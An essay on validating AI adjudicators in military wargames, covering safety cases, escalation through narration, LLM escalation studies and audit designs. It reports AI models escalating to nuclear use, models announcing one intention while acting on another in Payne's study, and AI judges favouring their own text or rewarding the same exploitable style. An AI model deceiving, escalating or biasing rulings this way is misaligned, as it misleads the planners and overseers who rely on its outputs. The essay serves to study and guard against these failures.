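Agreement among several models doesn't prove a ruling correct, because the models can share a mistake. Epstein gives an example from a separate test he built on Australian clinical policy, where every question has an answer in an official document. Eight AI systems gave the same wrong answer to one question, and an AI auditing the answer key then accepted their answer over the document's. Epstein offers this as an illustration, not an experiment.

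He also cites *PReMISE* (Roy and colleagues, 2026), which examined the written criteria that AI judges use and found that agreement between judges does not establish validity. Judges who agree closely may still be easy to exploit, because they can all reward the same trick. If every member of a panel gives extra points to plans written in the style of a staff college, a team that has learned the style will win arguments it should lose, and the panel's measured agreement will still be high.

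In 2017 the Military Operations Research Society working group that Epstein cites held that a valid game must not look sound while misleading its sponsor, and treated such a game as worse than a merely flawed one. A game that fails openly does less harm because nobody bases a plan on it. Stable odds and a fluent explanation of each ruling make a game appear more valid whether or not the rulings are good. The group also listed reliance on one adjudication technique, or a few chosen in advance, among the barriers to validity. An organiser who uses a single AI adjudicator throughout a series of games builds that reliance into the series.

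### The demand for a safety case

In a 2025 review of 100 unclassified studies, Matlin and colleagues classified games by how much creative freedom players and adjudicators had and by the novelty for observers. They argued that AI systems are rapidly approaching human experts in strategic planning and will one day surpass them. Because military organisations were already using language models in open-ended games to explore the consequences of real decisions, the reviewers called for more research on safety and on explaining what the models do.

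Matlin (July 2026) went further, arguing in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that no wargame that relies on a language model should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without "an auditable safety case". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and railways. "Auditable" means that an outsider can check the evidence.

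The strongest argument for requiring proof before use is that bad rulings are hard to detect. Bad code fails a test within minutes, but a bad ruling becomes a fact of the game, and every later decision makes sense in light of it. Matlin points out that the model's language determines both what an actor attempts and what becomes simulated reality, so one model can supply both a plan and the evidence that it worked. A commander who reads the report sees a coherent story, and if the commander moves ships because of it, the first real test may be a crisis that nobody can rerun. The burden of proof therefore belongs with whoever wants to use the game.

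Matlin also argues that ordinary benchmarks cannot establish safety in these settings. A benchmark measures average performance on questions written in advance, but a single ruling unlike any of those questions can decide a crisis game.

Matlin names five ways in which such games fail. In a game about a naval blockade, they could look like this.

Decision laundering would occur if a headquarters that already favoured running the blockade wrote the scenario, got a game in which the convoy arrived, and cited "the AI wargame" as its reason. Its preference would then look like a finding, and nobody would have to defend it. Adjudication opacity would mean that a critic who asked why the convoy arrived could not trace the ruling to a rule, a fact or a reason.

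Role collapse would occur if one model played the blockading admiral, ruled on the admiral's moves and wrote up the lessons. In a human game, different people do these jobs and check one another. A model may also favour its own work. Epstein cites a 2024 paper by Panickssery and colleagues in which AI judges favoured text they had written, and the bias was stronger in judges that were better at recognising their own text. Separate prompts would keep information private to each role, but would not remove a bias that all the roles share.

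A failure of strategic imagination would leave the move that mattered out of the report. The model might never propose insuring neutral ships to sail through the blockade, or might rule that the idea fails because its training data contains few examples of it. This failure is the hardest to detect from a log, which contains only the moves made and the rulings on them. Organisers can test directly for the remaining failure, escalation through adjudication.

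### How a narrator can start a war

Suppose Blue's players order a patrol boat to fire a warning shot near a Red trawler. The adjudicator could write that the shell lands in the water and the trawler turns back, or that the shell hits the trawler and kills 11 people. Neither account contradicts the order. After the second, Red's players will probably retaliate, and the record will show that Red chose to escalate.

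A small bias in the narration adds up over several turns. If a narrator makes a minor clash fatal on 5 per cent of turns, the chance of at least one such incident in ten turns is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent. If the rate is 15 per cent, the chance is 80 per cent.

An adjudicator can also encourage escalation through the outcomes it favors. If it usually lets threats succeed and offers of talks fail, players will learn to make threats, even if every description is calm. Omissions from the narration may also contribute. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* cites a 2021 hypothesis by Emery that highly abstract, computer-assisted games lead to more escalation, including nuclear use, because they hide the ethical and other non-material consequences of conflict. If Emery is right, reporting three ships sunk without mentioning the crews would make the next attack easier to order. Toning down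 the narration may therefore not prevent escalation.

### What the escalation studies measured

Most of the evidence on AI and escalation concerns players. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, found that five models of the time escalated crises, entered arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. According to Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), the model that escalated most was the one not trained on human feedback. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared models with 107 national security experts and found that the two groups' answers differed on how much aggression was appropriate. The models tested are now outdated, and so are their measured escalation rates. Epstein notes that both studies used AI as a player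 and that neither varied how the moves were adjudicated.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), a reply published soon afterwards, tested two simple changes that a user without technical skills could make and found that they substantially reduced escalation. The tendency to escalate therefore depends partly on the set-up, so it is risky to describe any model as warlike in general.

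*AI Arms and Influence* revived the argument in February 2026. In it, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading models play 21 nuclear crises against one another. On each turn a model reflected, forecast its opponent's move, and chose an action from a ladder that ran from surrender to nuclear war. According to Payne, the models could announce one intention and act on another, and could remember being deceived. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, or 20 of the 21.

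Slashdot quotes a news report that accidents happened in 86 per cent of the study's games, with an action going further than the model had intended. Because an opponent responds to what happened rather than what was intended, the accidents may have caused some of the later escalation. Rerunning the games with the same models and no accidents would show how much.

### The exchange in War on the Rocks

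Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, were not surprised by Payne's result. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and the doubts they express in private seldom reach the training data. Panda and Reddie admit that nobody can be sure how models weigh these influences.

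This explanation is about AI players, but it applies at least as well to an AI adjudicator. A model trained on hundreds of arguments that threats work may rule that they do. Such rulings would be worse than an aggressive AI player because they would affect the human players too.

League and Dawson replied in September with their own border crisis game, in which AI players used nuclear weapons only after Red received orders to settle the dispute on its own terms. When Red received tactical nuclear weapons but no such orders, both sides still avoided war, and neither staged the nuclear demonstrations seen in the first version. League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives, not the models' dispositions, cause escalation, but accept that they ran each version too few times to tell which explanation is right. They also point out that Payne's players chose moves from a menu, while theirs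 wrote moves in their own words.

That last difference affects the rulings as well as the players. When players write free text instead of picking an action from a menu, the adjudicator has to decide what the action is. For example, "we make clear that all options are open" could be a speech or a nuclear alert. A comparison of the two studies can't separate the effect of this added interpretation from the effect of free text on the players.

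The exchange ended without an agreed cause. In *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen*, a podcast from the same month, Schneider and McSpadden (2026) were still discussing why models tend to escalate when the stakes are open-ended. Schneider co-authored the 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues. Both essays in War on the Rocks call for more disciplined validation in the field, but they differ on what AI players are for. Panda and Reddie want AI mainly in supporting roles, such as helping game staff judge whether an unusual move is plausible. League and Dawson want AI players in games because AI will take part in real decisions, and a game should show how those decisions go under stress.

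### Separating the ruling from the players' choices

An organiser can find out whether an adjudicator is causing escalation by holding one side of the game still:

1. Save a few hundred positions together with the moves that players made in them.
2. Have several adjudicators rule on the same moves, among them a fixed rule or a human umpire.
3. Ask people who don't know which adjudicator wrote which account to rate how serious each result is.
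4. Give the different accounts of one position to new players and compare what they do next.

The third step measures the adjudicator's lean, and the fourth measures how much that lean changes the players' decisions. The organiser would need about 140 moves per adjudicator for a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 5 and 15 per cent of turns.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) did the reverse, holding the game's history fixed while studying players. In the game, two invented countries compete for a resource over ten rounds, choosing a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch. The researchers wrote the first nine rounds and asked nine models to decide only the last. They varied only the language of the prompt, so earlier events could not explain a difference in the final move. An experiment on narration could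 keep the language fixed and describe round nine in two ways.

Designers can also restrict what the narrator may add. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) describes a text adventure, built to test honesty, in which code decides every result and a model narrates it. The model may elaborate on the result but not extend it, and a scanner flags any fact a player could act on that did not come from the code. In the trawler example, the scanner would flag the 11 deaths if the rules had recorded only a warning shot. It could not catch a frightening description that added no facts.

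Epstein also suggests a "survivability audit", in which the designers show that a model could have done otherwise before anyone reports that it "chose" something. For a crisis game, they could run a script in which both sides make every reasonable concession. If the adjudicator still produces a war, the players' choices did not cause it.

### What a safety case for an adjudicator would contain

A safety case starts from one main claim. For the blockade game, that claim might be that no likely error by the adjudicator would change the advice in the report. It depends on several narrower claims, each with its own evidence and a result that would defeat it. The following set is an invented example.

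| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsor will use the game only to find weaknesses in the plan | A signed statement of purpose | A briefing that quotes the odds of winning |
| Decisive rulings rest on the game's rules and facts | A reviewer's check of each one | A decisive ruling based on an invented fact |
| Rulings do not favour a side or push towards war | Runs with the sides' names swapped, and the tests for escalation | Odds that change with the names, or a war despite every concession |
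| The odds are reasonable | Comparison with human rulings, past events or a simulation | A large gap in one direction |
| Umpires catch serious errors during play | Bad rulings that organisers plant in a rehearsal | Umpires who miss more than an agreed share |
| The advice does not depend on one adjudicator | Repeat runs and a second model | A conclusion that changes |

The organisers should choose the thresholds before they see the results, or they will be tempted to accept whatever the adjudicator achieved. The case also covers only the version they tested. They need to re-examine it if they change the model, the prompt or the type of scenario. For example, good rulings on convoys are little evidence that the adjudicator would rule well on a coup.

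Someone other than the game's designers should be able to reject the safety case. Otherwise, it could become another form of decision laundering, with the headquarters citing the safety case instead of an AI wargame.

Organisers can collect most of this evidence by keeping a log, though it takes time. Showing that the odds are reasonable is much harder, because organisers need something outside the adjudicator to compare the odds with.

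### Blind human rulings

Epstein plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of his 378 actions without seeing the AI's draft rulings. He had not run this audit by October 2026. He considers it the only test in his programme that can show which rulings are right.

Forty rulings are enough to answer one of his questions, whether the players were too modest or the adjudicators are lenient. Every adjudicator he tried gave the players better odds than they had claimed for themselves, by about 16 points in the case of the rulebook. If the gap between the wargamers' odds and the AI's has a standard deviation of 20 points across actions, the average gap over 40 actions would have a margin of error of 1.96 × 20 / √40, or about 6 points. Leniency of 16 points would be well outside that margin.

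A random sample of 40 actions is too small to show which of two adjudicators is better. The panel and the rulebook gave different outcomes on only 40 of the 378 actions, so the sample would contain about four of them. Epstein could instead give the wargamers all 40 disputed actions and apply the wargamers' odds to the original rolls. They would have to side with the same adjudicator on at least 27 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. But this would not test the other 338 actions, on which the panel and the rulebook agree and could both be wrong.

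The test also assumes that the wargamers are right. Two people from the same profession may share a false belief, as eight AI systems did about clinical policy. The wargamers should rule separately, because the gap between their rulings shows how much precision to expect. If they differ by 25 points on a typical action, an AI that differs from each of them by 20 is doing well. They also need the same information as the AI. Epstein's adjudicators saw less than a human umpire normally would, and a wargamer who knew the whole game might give different odds for that reason alone.

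### Past events and trusted simulations

An organiser could test the adjudicator against real operations, whose results no umpire chose. The organiser would describe the situation as it stood before the operation, ask for the odds, and compare them with what happened. Each operation happened only once, however, so testing the odds requires a group of cases. If the adjudicator gives one operation a 30 per cent chance and it succeeds, the ruling may still have been right. Even with 20 events that the adjudicator put at 70 per cent, of which 14 took place, the underlying rate could still be anywhere from 48 to 85 per cent.

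A model has probably also read about the outcomes of historical battles, so asking it about Midway tests its memory. Organisers can change the names and places, then ask the model to identify the event and discard any case it recognises, or they can use events from after its training data ends. The choice of cases can also mislead, because people write fewer books about crises that fade away than about those that end in war. Panda and Reddie note that no two states have ever fought a nuclear war, so there are no cases for testing rulings on the gravest question.

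An organiser can run a trusted simulation as many times as needed and compare the adjudicator's estimates with the results. If a missile model sinks the frigate in 620 of 1,000 runs, an estimate of 60 per cent is close and one of 90 per cent is not. Organisers of games such as Global 21, which Compton and colleagues describe, already have a simulation. But this test measures agreement with the simulation, which may be wrong. An adjudicator that accounted for night-vision equipment would have disagreed with the outdated college simulation that Rubel recalls. Simulations also cover the actions that least need an AI adjudicator, so a good score on missiles is weak evidence that the adjudicator can rule well on a governor's loyalty.

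The tests are worth combining because their weaknesses differ. A simulation can check the combat rulings, recent events can check some of the political ones, and blind human rulings can cover actions that neither can check. If all three showed that the adjudicator's rulings favored the attacker too much, a real bias would be a more likely explanation than an error shared by the tests.

### Whether the standard is fair

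Human-run games rarely meet this standard. League and Dawson found that most of the self-described analytic games they reviewed did not adequately measure statistical significance, account for bias or run enough control games. Human players are also strongly biased towards action because they came to play. If a sponsor may act on one weekend's game under one human umpire, it seems odd to demand a safety case only when the umpire is a machine.

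This is a good argument for asking more of human games, but a weaker one for asking less of AI. One human umpire's mistaken belief affects the games that umpire runs, while a popular model could repeat the same mistake in games at dozens of headquarters, whose reports would then appear to confirm one another. The worry dates back to at least 1979, when Brewer and Blair, cited by Shrivastava and colleagues, warned that computer simulations of crises might mislead policymakers.

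Another reply is that no wargame should be judged on correctness. *The Use and Abuse of War Games* (CDR Salamander, 2026) quotes Charles Edward Gehrke's complaint in the *Naval War College Review* that people keep judging wargames as forecasts or as substitutes for proof, standards the games are "structurally unsuited to meet". Gehrke thinks they teach people to recognise threats. A game with that aim needs plausible and varied rulings, and its safety case can be short if the report makes no forecasts. In practice, though, people tend to include vivid results in briefings, whatever the designers intended.

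Training games need less proof for a similar reason. Matlin's demand for proof concerns planning, doctrine, policy and crisis response, whereas in training an instructor can correct a bad ruling the same afternoon. Training games still need some proof, because an uncorrected lesson may end up in a real plan years later. The effort can be roughly scaled to the danger, which is greatest, according to Defense One, when a new game system is applied to a poorly understood problem.

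The last objection is that a ban would prevent the tests that could supply the proof. Matlin's position avoids this because it restricts only how people use the results, not whether they run the games. Matlin even recommends open-ended wargames for stress-testing AI systems that influence decisions, but denies that passing such a test amounts to a safety case. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game of this kind. In November 2025 the institute, part of George Mason University, had NATO defence attachés play against an AI-run Russia in an invented Arctic crisis. The game was meant to test whether the AI made a credible adversary, not to train the attachés or judge NATO's decisions.

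Organisers could test an AI adjudicator in a similar way by having it rule in the background while a human umpire runs the game. The players would never see its rulings, so it could not harm them, and the organisers would get a second opinion on every action. Epstein calls this shadow adjudication. He can't try it at the exercise open to him because its ethics approval does not allow the change.
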